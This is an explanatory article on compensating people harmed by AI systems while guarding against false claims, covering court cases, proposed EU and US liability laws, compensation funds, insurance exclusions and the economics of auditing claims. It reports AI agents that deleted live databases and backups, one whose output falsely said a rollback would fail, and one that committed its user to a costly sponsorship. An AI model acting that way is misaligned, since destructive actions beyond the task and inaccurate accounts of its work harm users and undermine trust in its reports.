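# Compensating people harmed by AI without paying fabricated claims

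## How people harmed by AI are compensated, and how a claim can be false

Compensation for AI harm is money that people or firms receive after an AI system has injured them, misled them, damaged their reputation or destroyed their property. Some of it comes from a compensation scheme, which is a standing arrangement for paying people who have been harmed. A scheme can be an insurance policy, a court-approved settlement fund or a public fund. Its staff did not see the harm happen, so they decide mostly from what the claimant sends them, which can be false. Insurers have always faced this problem, but generative AI has made it worse, because anyone can now produce a convincing photograph, invoice or chat transcript for almost nothing, and because harm done by an AI system may leave no trace except text on a screen.

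### Where the money comes from

Some people harmed by AI sue for compensation. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

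Claims over more serious harms have a shorter track record. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed court dockets up to 25 October 2026 and found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. In the one substantive ruling, in May 2025, a federal judge allowed Megan Garcia to proceed with most of her claims against the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The parties then settled, and the terms are not on the docket. Plaintiffs continue to file suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reviewed eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs.

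When one settlement covers many people, the defendant usually pays into a fund, and a firm called a claims administrator checks the claims and pays them from it. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors works this way. The families suing Character.AI also settled as a group, but a referee approved each settlement separately, on 11 October 2026 according to Moen. The company filed for bankruptcy protection the next day. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company may be unable to pay anyone who comes forward with a claim now.

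Two kinds of insurance can help, and claimants have to prove different things under each. If a harmed firm's own policy covers lost data, the firm has to show its insurer that the data are gone and that the policy covers the cause, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. An AI firm's liability insurance pays on that firm's behalf, so the harmed person generally has to establish that the firm owes them something before the insurer pays, or at least make the case strong enough to settle.

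A company may also pay voluntarily. Air Canada offered Moffatt a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt did not accept it. Compensation could also come from a public fund financed by taxes or a levy on AI firms, though such funds are so far mostly proposals.

### How often anyone pays

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) tried to count the responses to AI incidents. They used all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents drawn mainly from news reports. They identified ten kinds of response, from public outcry to changes in the law, in a sample of 200 incidents that had some tangible follow-up. They then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to mark which of the ten occurred in each of the 1,060 incidents.

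Those responsible for the harm made a public statement in 541 incidents, or 51%. Someone started legal action in 176. Harmed people received money or something else of material value in 65, about 6%, and AI companies provided it in 53 of those. The sums vary widely. DoorDash paid $2.5 million to end a class action over misleading tipping practices, while a Milan court ordered Google to pay one entrepreneur €3,800 for reputational damage caused by autocomplete suggestions. A background-check company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million in relief over inaccurate reports, without a court ruling. None of these three cases involved a chatbot or an agent (an AI system that uses other software to carry out tasks by itself), so they are an imperfect guide to current claims.

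The 6% figure is also rough. Journalists seldom hear about quiet refunds, so the repository probably misses many private payments. But the figure could be too high, because the model's coding of compensation matched the researchers' own on only 16 of the 20 incidents they checked. Compensation is rare enough that even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly coded compensation in just 3% of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 incidents counted as compensated would be errors. The figure counts incidents rather than people, so a class action that pays thousands of people counts the same as a payment to one entrepreneur in Milan. Still, compensation would be the normal outcome only if a great many payments were hidden.

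### One claim, from loss to decision

In an invented example, a nine-person firm that services boilers has an insurance policy covering data loss caused by AI agents. One Friday evening its office manager asks an AI agent to merge duplicate entries in the customer database, and on Monday the database is empty. The firm notifies the insurer that day and later claims £40,000: £28,000 for temporary staff to re-enter the records from paper job sheets, and £12,000 for annual services that customers missed because nobody reminded them.

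The firm sends the form with screenshots of the empty database, invoices from a staffing agency and the interaction log, which shows what the office manager typed and what the agent answered and did. A claims handler reads these and may ask for more, then pays the claim in full or in part, refuses it, or orders an audit, which is a more thorough and expensive check. If the insurer pays, it may try to recover the money from the agent's maker. The firm can complain or sue if the insurer refuses.

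The handler needs to know who the claimant is, whether the loss occurred, whether the AI system caused it, and how large the loss was, and a claim can be false on any of these points.

A claimant's identity is harder to verify than it looks. The person who filed the form may have copied the firm's details from a public register and have no other connection with it. Even if the claim does come from the firm, another insurer may already have paid the firm for the same weekend.

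The firm may have overstated its loss. The database may never have held more than a few dozen customers, or the firm may have a full copy that it has not mentioned. The firm may also be wrong in good faith, and two real cases show how this can happen. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was testing it. The agent's output stated that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. If Lemkin had believed the output and copied it into a claim form, the claim would have been seriously false, though Lemkin would not have been lying. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes a case similar to the boiler firm's. Jeremy Crane, whose company PocketOS makes software for car rental firms, announced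 on a Saturday that a coding agent had wiped the production database and its backups in about nine seconds, and that three months of reservations were gone. On Sunday Crane reported that Railway, the company hosting the data, had restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive learning of the problem. PocketOS had still been through some 30 hours of chaos, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than Crane had announced on Saturday.

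Cause is harder to establish. An employee, rather than the agent, may have emptied the boiler firm's database by hand on Saturday. Even when the agent did it, other causes may have contributed. Railway's chief executive pointed out that the PocketOS agent had an access token with full permissions, and that it had called an old part of Railway's system that lacked the usual delay before deletion. The agent, the customer's token and the host's software all contributed to that deletion, so a claim that named only the agent would be incomplete but not false.

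Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that such cases are difficult because the user may not have chosen the harmful step and the developer may not have foreseen it. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos and woke to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would have courts check the interaction log for the human's aim, a chain of steps leading from that aim to the harm, the agent's permissions, and any confirmation before a high-risk act. In the boiler firm's log, the aim was to merge duplicates, which normally involves deleting some entries but not all of them. The firm had given the agent full access, and nobody confirmed the deletion. This is enough to suggest that the agent deleted the entries, but it leaves open how much of the blame the firm should carry for giving it full access.

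The amount of a claim can be wrong without anyone lying. Moffatt claimed C$880 after making a ten-dollar subtraction error and treating the quoted bereavement fare as if it included taxes and airport charges. The Civil Resolution Tribunal put the loss at C$650.88, so the claim was about 35% too high, but nothing in its decision suggests dishonesty.

### Fabricated, exaggerated and misattributed claims

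A fabricated claim is for a harm that did not happen, or that happened to someone else. The boiler firm's claim is fabricated if the database is intact or the claimant is an impostor. An exaggerated claim overstates the loss from a real harm. For instance, re-entering the records might have cost £9,000, but the firm got a friend at the staffing agency to invoice £28,000. A misattributed claim is for a real loss that the named AI system did not cause. The firm might blame the agent for an employee's mistake because its policy covers agents but not employees. It might also sincerely believe the agent was responsible because the agent was the last thing anyone remembers using.

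What a scheme owes depends on these differences. The UK Supreme Court's *Versloot Dredging BV & Anor v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016) sorts dishonest insurance claims in a similar way. An insurer owes nothing on a fabricated claim. If the insured dishonestly exaggerates a genuine claim, the insurer need not pay even the justified part. The case itself concerned a lie told to support a valid claim. Water had flooded a ship's engine room, and a manager, frustrated by the insurers' delay, falsely told the insurers' solicitors that the crew had reported an alarm. The insurers owed about €3.2 million whether or not this was true, and the court held by four to one that the owners could still recover the money.

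Generative AI makes this kind of lie much easier. Suppose the boiler firm really did lose its records to the agent but never saved the log, and the office manager has a chatbot write a plausible one. A handler who spots the forged log will naturally but wrongly conclude that the firm invented the loss as well.

### When the claimant provokes the harm

Suppose the boiler firm was already planning to abandon its old database, and the office manager spent Friday evening deliberately giving the agent confusing instructions until it deleted everything. The claimant is who it says it is, the records are gone, the agent deleted them, and the invoices may be accurate. The claim passes on all four points, but the insurer still should not pay it.

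Provoking an AI into causing harm in order to claim for it is like burning down an insured house. Lord Sumption's judgment in the ship case quotes a judge of 1866 who thought it "clear" that a man who burns down his own house cannot recover. But provoking an AI takes little effort and can look innocent. The same request can produce different behaviour on different attempts, so a cheat can work on a copy of the database, try repeatedly, and submit only the attempt that went wrong. This leaves no physical evidence such as petrol, only some odd instructions, which honest users also type all the time.

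Companies have already accused claimants in court of manufacturing a harm, though those claimants say they were exposing one. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI responded that the newspaper had exploited a bug and tried tens of thousands of times to get the allegedly infringing text, according to Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results* (2024). The newspaper answered that prompting ChatGPT with the opening words or sentences of its articles was enough to produce the text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). Two years later, OpenAI was still asking the judge to make the newspaper hand over the prompts behind one exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

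Google made a similar argument when the activist Robby Starbuck sued it for defamation over false chatbot statements. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "If you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading." Claims Journal (2026) reported that a Delaware judge let the case go ahead in July 2026. This suggests that defendants will often accuse people of provoking AI systems for money, and that resolving the accusation will depend on who kept the prompts. It isn't evidence that people do provoke AI systems for money.

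### Two ways to get it wrong

A scheme can wrongly pay a false claim or wrongly refuse a genuine one. With the same evidence, a handler who tries to make fewer mistakes of one kind will tend to make more of the other. To see why, suppose that of 1,000 claims for deleted records, 900 are genuine and 100 are false.

| What the scheme relies on | Genuine claims it refuses | False claims it pays |
|---|---|---|
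| Screenshots from the claimant | 45 | 40 |
| A complete log and a technician's report, both from the claimant | 180 | 10 |
| A deletion record straight from the company hosting the data | 45 | 10 |

Requiring the full log and report instead of screenshots stops 30 false payments but turns away another 135 honest firms, which did not save the log or could not afford the technician. Whether a scheme should accept that exchange depends on the sums and on how much harm a refusal does. The host's record works better than either because honest firms can get it easily and it is hard to forge. Demanding more paperwork often has the opposite effect, because a liar can now use a chatbot to produce it faster than a nine-person firm can find it.

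Insurers pass the cost of fraud on to their other customers through higher premiums, as the UK Supreme Court noted, whereas the cost of a wrongful refusal falls on one claimant. Wrongful refusals are also hard to see from the outside, because an honest firm that gives up after a refusal looks the same in the scheme's figures as a liar whom the handler caught.

Moffatt's case shows how much a claim can depend on the company's evidence. The tribunal required proof only on the balance of probabilities (that the claim was more likely true than not), and the main evidence of the chatbot's answer was a screenshot. Anyone could fake such a screenshot today, but Air Canada had already admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", so nobody needed to examine the screenshot. Air Canada was also best placed to give evidence of the price of a bereavement fare but gave none, so the tribunal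 accepted the $380 that Moffatt recalled hearing over the telephone. Accepting the claimant's account when the company offers no evidence protects honest claimants who cannot get the company's records, though it would also protect a dishonest one if the company had lost the records that would have exposed the lie.

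## What proposed AI funds, laws and insurance would require a claimant to prove

In an ordinary negligence lawsuit, the claimant must prove that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused the harm, and how large the loss was. In a product liability lawsuit, the claimant must prove a product defect instead of carelessness. Both are hard to prove against an AI company. Tran points out in *Who Foots the Bill?* that even a model's developers often cannot explain how it got from an input to an output. Several firms may also have supplied the data, trained the model and built it into a product, and each may have done its own part properly. The defendant usually has the records that could settle the matter. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs reveal too little about their safety measures and testing, which makes it hard to establish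 liability after a harm.

Legislators and researchers have responded with laws and funds that relieve claimants of some of this proof. The amount of relief varies widely, and the researchers who designed the funds wrote almost nothing about how dishonest claimants could exploit it.

### Laws that make a defect easier to prove

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is the most cautious of these laws and the only one that legislators have passed. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply it to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were careful. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for business, and loss of data not used for work.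 So the boiler firm could not claim for its customer database, and Moffatt could not have claimed for an overpriced ticket.

Suppose an AI system controlling a family's heating shuts the boiler down during a hard frost, and a burst pipe ruins the ground floor. The family has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as that night's system records, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court will also presume a defect if the family shows that the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes causation if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively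 difficult, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A family whose ground floor never flooded gains nothing from these rules, because no presumption covers the damage itself. The manufacturer, like the family, can also ask the court to order disclosure of evidence, such as the plumber's report, if it can show why it needs that evidence to counter the claim. A family that switched the heating off to save money, and now blames the AI system, is in a stronger position because the flood is real and is what a heating failure would cause. If the manufacturer kept no records showing who switched the boiler off, a court may accept that the family cannot reasonably prove more.

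In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. This was sensible, because a claimant cannot see what happens inside the company but can usually give some evidence of what happened outside it. In *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, Fernandez (2023) argued for going further and making providers of general-purpose AI strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. Fernandez was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In February 2025 the Commission instead announced that it would withdraw the proposal,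 whose limited scope had by then been widely criticized, according to Tran.

American bills include similar ideas. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would let people sue the developers of defective AI systems in federal court. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a claimant could in some cases ask the court to infer a design defect without identifying a specific one. Such an inference starts from the incident, so it is only as reliable as the evidence that the incident happened as the claimant describes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *AI LEAD Act*, adds that a business using someone else's AI system would be liable if it had substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, instead lists factors for deciding whether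 a model is defective.

### Laws that drop fault and defect altogether

The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), is much stronger. It would make developers of the most powerful models pay for catastrophic harm without any proof of negligence or defect, much as the law already treats companies that use explosives. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary of the bill, gives the reason: "Victims can't prove what they can't see." A developer would be liable even if its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. All the developers who contributed to a model would be liable together, and could then dispute their shares among themselves.

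The bill treats harm as catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, serious injury to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Claimants would still have to show that a frontier model caused their harm. The bill contains no presumption of causation and no provision on false claims.

Such a provision could matter despite the thresholds, because the 100 deaths don't have to come from a single disaster, which nobody could fabricate. The bill adds together all the deaths that a single developer's models cause over any twelve months, which could include suicides of people in different places who had talked to the same chatbot. Suppose a chatbot was responsible for 97 deaths in a year. If a court wrongly attributed three more to it, the developer would become strictly liable for all 100. A misattributed claim normally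 costs a scheme only what it pays on that claim, but here it could determine whether 97 other families have a case under the bill. Their lawyers would have a strong reason to look for more deaths. Inflated repair costs could push property damage past $1 billion in the same way.

The Trump administration wants the threat of lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI companies careful. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt current law can do this. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult to apply to an agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable for the result.

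Two proposals in Congress would fill part of this gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack, so a claimant would have to argue about what was reasonable. Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a discussion draft released on 7 October 2026, would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc.

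According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties in particular to sue. A third party might be a company whose server was damaged by a stranger's AI agent. The company can show the damage, but it never used the agent and has no interaction log, so it may not know whose agent was responsible. Removing the need to prove a lack of care would not help it find out. It would need records from the developer or the stranger, and neither would be keen to hand them over.

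### Funds that pay without a lawsuit

Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) argues that some AI systems behave in ways nobody could foresee, so a victim may suffer a real loss and have no case. It proposes a fund modelled on deposit guarantee schemes, which repay savers when a bank fails. AI companies would pay into a fund for their sector in advance, with riskier companies paying more. The fund would compensate people who cannot establish liability because the failure or the harm was unforeseeable, or because a lawsuit would be too complex or expensive. Claimants would file the grounds for an award and would give up the right to sue if they accepted one.

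Many of the fund's claims would then be ones that fail in court, either because the harm was unforeseeable or because the claim is untrue. The fund would have the difficult job of telling these apart. Suppose the boiler firm sues the agent's maker and loses. The fund should pay if the judge found that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, but not if the judge found that an employee had probably deleted the records. If the firm goes straight to the fund, the fund's own staff have to work out which of these is true without a judge's findings.

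Erdélyi and Erdélyi discuss moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the cost, and mention limiting payments and making claimants bear part of their losses. They do not discuss false claims.

A European fund that a legal scholar proposed in 2024 would pay only for physical and mental injuries caused by high-risk AI systems, as the EU's AI Act defines them, and would leave property damage to the courts. Companies that put these systems on the market would pay into the fund, or their distributors would if the companies were based outside the EU. An injured person would not have to prove that the system was defective, because arguments about defects would delay payment. One assessor would decide simple claims using a list of injuries, and a panel of three would decide complex ones.

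That proposal contains no rules against false claims either, even though it draws on older funds that have some. The international fund for oil pollution does not have to pay people who cannot prove that the damage came from an incident involving a ship. It can also refuse or reduce payment to people who contributed to their own damage, and a similar rule for AI would apply to claimants who provoke a system into harming them. The Dutch fund for victims of violent crime does not pay for losses that someone else has covered, which guards against paying twice for the same loss. An AI fund could copy all three rules without asking honest claimants for much more evidence. An assessor could also compare a claim with the reports of serious incidents that the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems require from companies. A missing report would prove little, though, since the company may never have heard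 about the injury.

Tran proposes that the state pay for harm caused by AI systems, but only those in regulatory sandboxes, where a company tests a new product in real conditions while a regulator supervises and relaxes some of the usual rules. Claimants would have to prove that they suffered harm and that the AI system caused it, but not that anyone was at fault or that the system was defective. Fault can be harder to prove in a sandbox because the company may have done what the regulator allowed. Existing sandboxes generally leave the company liable, and Utah's law expressly protects the state from liability. Tran argues that a state that designs and supervises an experiment shares responsibility for the results.

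Tran argues that opaque systems make causation hard to prove, but would still require claimants to prove it. This leaves much of the problem unsolved, though it does keep out some misattributed claims. Claims are also easier to check in a sandbox, because the regulator knows which company was testing which product and when. If the trial had registered participants, the fund could quickly reject a claim from someone who only pretended to take part, which it could not do for a chatbot with a hundred million users. Tran leaves the detailed design to others and does not mention false claims.

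### How the US vaccine program presumes causation

Tran's model is the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis had driven manufacturers out of the market, and by 1984 only one American company still made it. Congress wanted to keep vaccines available and to pay the few people they injured. A small tax on each dose pays for the awards, and injured people generally have to apply to the program before they can sue a manufacturer. The comparison with AI is weaker on the effect of lawsuits because, as Tran acknowledges, liability rules have not yet demonstrably held back AI innovation.

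The program has a table in which each row lists a vaccine, an injury, and how soon after vaccination the first symptoms must appear. For example, anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, must begin within four hours of a tetanus vaccine. If a claimant's case fits a row, the program presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government shows that something else did. A claimant whose case fits no row can still apply but must prove causation, usually with help from medical experts.

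Even with this presumption of causation, the claimant needs evidence of the vaccination, the injury and the timing. The law forbids an award based on the claimant's word alone, without medical records or a medical opinion. Much of this evidence comes from records that clinics made before anyone considered a claim.

The time limit also excludes most coincidental illnesses. Suppose that 10 million people receive a vaccine, and that each year 3 in every 10,000 people develop a certain illness for unrelated reasons. About 3,000 of the vaccinated people will develop it within a year, but only one or two will do so within four hours, which is 1/2,190 of a year. If the vaccine causes 50 cases in those four hours, nearly all the money goes to people it injured.

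An AI table would often lack this protection. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot every day, and a table presumes that it caused any psychotic episode that begins within a day of using it. At the same background rate, all 3,000 unrelated cases would qualify, because daily users are always within a day of their last conversation. If the chatbot really caused another 300 episodes, ten of every eleven payments would go to people it had not harmed, even if every claimant were honest.

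A table would work better for harms that follow quickly from a single recorded act. One row might create a presumption that an agent deleted any records that disappeared while it was logged in with permission to delete them. The boiler firm would then only need to show, ideally with the hosting company's data, when the agent was logged in and when the records disappeared. An employee could have deleted them at the same moment, but that is unlikely unless the employee was trying to frame the agent. The table would be harder to keep up to date than one for vaccines, which can stay the same for years. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a presumption that was reasonable for one model may be wrong for the next.

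### Insurance policies and exclusions

Most of these laws and funds do not exist yet, so for now many firms will rely on insurance. An ordinary liability policy that never mentions AI may still cover harm done by a firm's chatbot because nothing in it excludes such harm, but insurers have started to add exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for much of the US market, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI.

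An exclusion changes who has to prove what the AI did. In general, policyholders must show that their loss falls within the policy, while the insurer must show that an exclusion applies. If the boiler firm has a policy for data loss caused by AI agents, it has to show that the agent emptied the database. If it has a general data-loss policy with an AI exclusion, the insurer has to show this to avoid paying. A dishonest firm would therefore blame the agent for an employee's mistake under the first policy, and an employee for the agent's mistake under the second. As exclusions spread, insurers should expect false claims that hide an AI system's involvement as well as ones that invent it.

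Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched one that covers a business when customers or others sue it over an AI tool that has underperformed. It pays only if the insurer judges that the tool has become worse than it was at the start, for example because a chatbot that used to give correct answers 95% of the time now does so only 85% of the time. This is a good defence against fabrication, because a faked screenshot of one wrong answer is weak evidence of a decline in average accuracy. But it would also exclude many genuine harms. For example, Air Canada's chatbot could have misled Moffatt even if its performance had never declined.

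An insurer may also be able to check claims better if it already knows the company. Cristian Trout, a researcher who has studied nuclear power insurance, argues that insurers can act almost as regulators of frontier AI developers if the law makes the developers clearly liable and requires them to insure. Trout expects those insurers to model the risks, monitor the developers and advise them on preventing losses. An insurer that had inspected a developer's record-keeping before an accident would know which logs should exist afterwards. This would not help much with small claims, where close supervision would cost more than it saved.

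One proposal is a mutual insurer owned jointly by the frontier AI developers it covers, like the one US nuclear operators own. The members would understand the technology, and because they would share the cost of claims, they would have a reason to check each other's. But they would have the same reason to resist claims from outsiders, including genuine ones. A mutual would therefore probably be better at catching false claims than at paying genuine ones.

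### What proof of fault was checking

Victims often cannot prove fault or causation because the company has the evidence, but dropping any requirement of proof also removes an obstacle to false claims. Supporters of strict liability can reply that claimants no longer have to prove fault but must still prove loss, as they must under every one of these designs whose terms are settled enough to compare.

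| Scheme | What the claimant no longer has to prove | What the claimant still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Carelessness, and in some cases the defect or its link to the damage | The damage, and enough facts to make the claim plausible |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Carelessness or a defect | The harm, its cause, and that the total harm was catastrophic |
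| Erdélyi and Erdélyi's guarantee schemes | That anyone could have foreseen the harm | The loss and the grounds for an award |
| European fund for high-risk AI | Carelessness or a defect | The injury, and that a high-risk system caused it |
| Tran's sandbox scheme | Carelessness or a defect | The harm, and that the AI system caused it |
| US vaccine program, for an injury in the table | Carelessness, a defect or causation | The vaccination, the injury and the timing |

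Proof of fault is a poor test of whether a claimant is honest, because it concerns how the company behaved. If a chatbot's maker ignored warnings about a flaw, evidence of that helps every user who sues, including any who invented their injuries. Someone seriously injured by a careful company's product loses a negligence case despite telling the truth.

A lawsuit about fault exposes some false claims. Each side demands documents from the other and questions its witnesses, and experts try to reconstruct what the system did. A firm that falsely claimed an AI system had deleted its database would struggle to keep up the lie. The expense of a lawsuit also discourages people from making false claims, though it discourages honest people with small losses too. Legislators who drop proof of fault should therefore expect more false claims and more honest claims for small losses, and should make sure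 that somebody still examines the incident.

Dropping proof of causation is riskier, because a presumption lets through claims that blame the AI system for losses it didn't cause, unless the other side can disprove them. The vaccine program can accept that risk for injuries that appear soon after a recorded vaccination. For most harms from chatbots, it would be safer to make companies disclose their logs and to presume causation only against those that refuse.

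Funds can also remove the opponent a claimant would face under strict liability. A developer facing a strict liability lawsuit will pay its own lawyers to look for lies, but it has less reason to do so if a fund pays the claim. It might still object to a false claim under Erdélyi and Erdélyi's scheme if payouts raised its future contributions. Under Tran's scheme, the state pays and the process is meant to be non-adversarial, so the developer would have little financial reason to object. The vaccine program is also no-fault, but claimants still face an opponent. The Department of Health and Human Services responds to each claim, its medical staff review the records, and government lawyers can contest the award.

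## When a false claim pays: the economics of checking

If no one contests claims, the scheme has to look for lies itself, and examining every claim closely would cost too much. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for insurers and tax authorities. They usually start with what a dishonest claimant expects to gain, then ask how often the insurer must check claims to reduce that gain to zero.

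### The liar's calculation

Suppose the owner of a small firm is considering falsely telling its insurer that an AI agent deleted the firm's customer records. The claim would pay L pounds, and forging the invoices and the interaction log would cost c. The insurer audits a share p of such claims, and an audit exposes a false one with probability d. An owner who is caught receives no payout and also loses F, which covers any fine, the legal costs and the trouble of finding another insurer.

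To catch the owner, the insurer has to pick the claim for an audit and then see through it, which happens with probability p × d. The owner spends c either way, so the average gain from lying is

(1 − pd)L − pdF − c, which is the same as L − c − pd(L + F).

Lying therefore pays when L − c is greater than pd(L + F). The lowest audit rate that makes it not worth the trouble is

p* = (L − c) / (d(L + F)).

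An equation in *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2012) reduces to the same formula for a claimant who cares only about the average result, except that c there is the discomfort of lying rather than the price of a forgery. A claimant who dislikes risk would give up on a false claim at a lower audit rate. A gang that files hundreds of claims can more or less count on getting the average result.

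An owner might file a false claim for £3,000 and face a £3,000 penalty if caught. The forgery might cost £300 with a crooked bookkeeper or £5 with a chatbot.

| Cost of the forgery | Chance that an audit exposes it | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| £300 | 90% | 50% |
| £5 | 90% | 55% |
| £300 | 50% | 90% |
| £5 | 50% | 99.8% |

Cheaper forgery makes little difference here, because £300 was only a tenth of what the owner hoped to get. But if forgeries become convincing enough that the chance of exposure falls just below 50%, lying pays even when the insurer audits every claim.

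Small claims work the other way round. If faking the evidence for a £20 refund on a faulty AI service used to take £25 worth of someone's time, nobody would have bothered, even if the company never checked. Once the fake costs 5p, the liar stands to gain £19.95. With a £20 penalty and audits that catch 90% of fakes, the company would have to audit 55% of claims to remove the incentive to lie. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, put the cost of one audit at a large European motor insurer at €280, and at that price the company would spend several times as much on audits as on refunds. A £3,000 penalty would bring the necessary audit rate below 1%, but few companies could collect that much over a £20 claim.

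For large claims, the greater danger from generative AI is that fakes become harder to detect. For small claims, it is that fakes become cheaper to produce, because the cost of faking a claim was all that protected many small payments, and audits are too expensive to replace it.

### Which claims to check

*Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) divides the research into two main approaches. Under costly verification, the insurer can learn the truth by paying for an audit. Under costly falsification, the claimant spends money to misrepresent a loss.

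The first approach goes back to *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), which considers two people who agree to share a risk. Only one of them can see the size of the loss, unless somebody pays for verification, which always reveals the truth. Townsend shows that any payment made without verification must be the same whatever the loss. If one unchecked claim brought £500 and another brought £900, everyone would make the £900 claim. The best contract with fixed rules leaves small losses uninsured, so nobody has to verify them, and requires verification of every claim for a larger loss. This is one explanation of why insurance policies have an excess.

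Deterring lies doesn't require checking every larger claim, though. If audits never fail and the insurer audits everyone, a liar is certain to lose, so the insurer could skip a few audits and lying still wouldn't pay. Townsend found that random checks can do better than fixed ones. Two economists showed in 1989 that some random auditing is best under very general conditions, and that the insurer should reward people when an audit finds they told the truth.

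Rewarding claimants whose claims are audited and found genuine makes lying less attractive. Suppose the insurer pays £2,900 on claims it doesn't audit and £3,100 on those it audits and finds genuine. If it audits half the claims, honest claimants still get £3,000 on average, while a liar who escapes the audit gets only £2,900. Fagart and Picard (1999), in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, reach a similar result, in which unverified claims bear an additional excess that verified ones do not.

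A settlement fund often has a fixed sum to share out and a fixed number of investigators. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study this kind of problem, where a principal who can check only some people must divide something among all of them, and each wants as much as possible. Their solution randomly audits people who report above a cutoff and adjusts the shares so that modest reports are worth making.

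In practice insurers choose which claims to check by looking for warning signs rather than at random. Dionne and colleagues analysed 1,802 car theft and collision files and found 13 signs that were more common in fraudulent or suspect claims, such as falsified documents, an unclear account of the accident, pestering for a quick settlement, and a policy that began shortly before the loss. They then calculated which combinations of signs should trigger an audit.

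Using the warning signs to choose which claims to audit saves much more than choosing at random. About 8% of this insurer's claims were fraudulent and the average claim was €1,284, so a random audit, which costs €280, would save about €103 on average. The best policy using the warning signs audits 67% of the false claims but only 4% of the honest ones, and 58% of its audits find fraud. Dionne and colleagues estimate that on 500,000 claims it would save €21 million of the €51 million lost to fraud.

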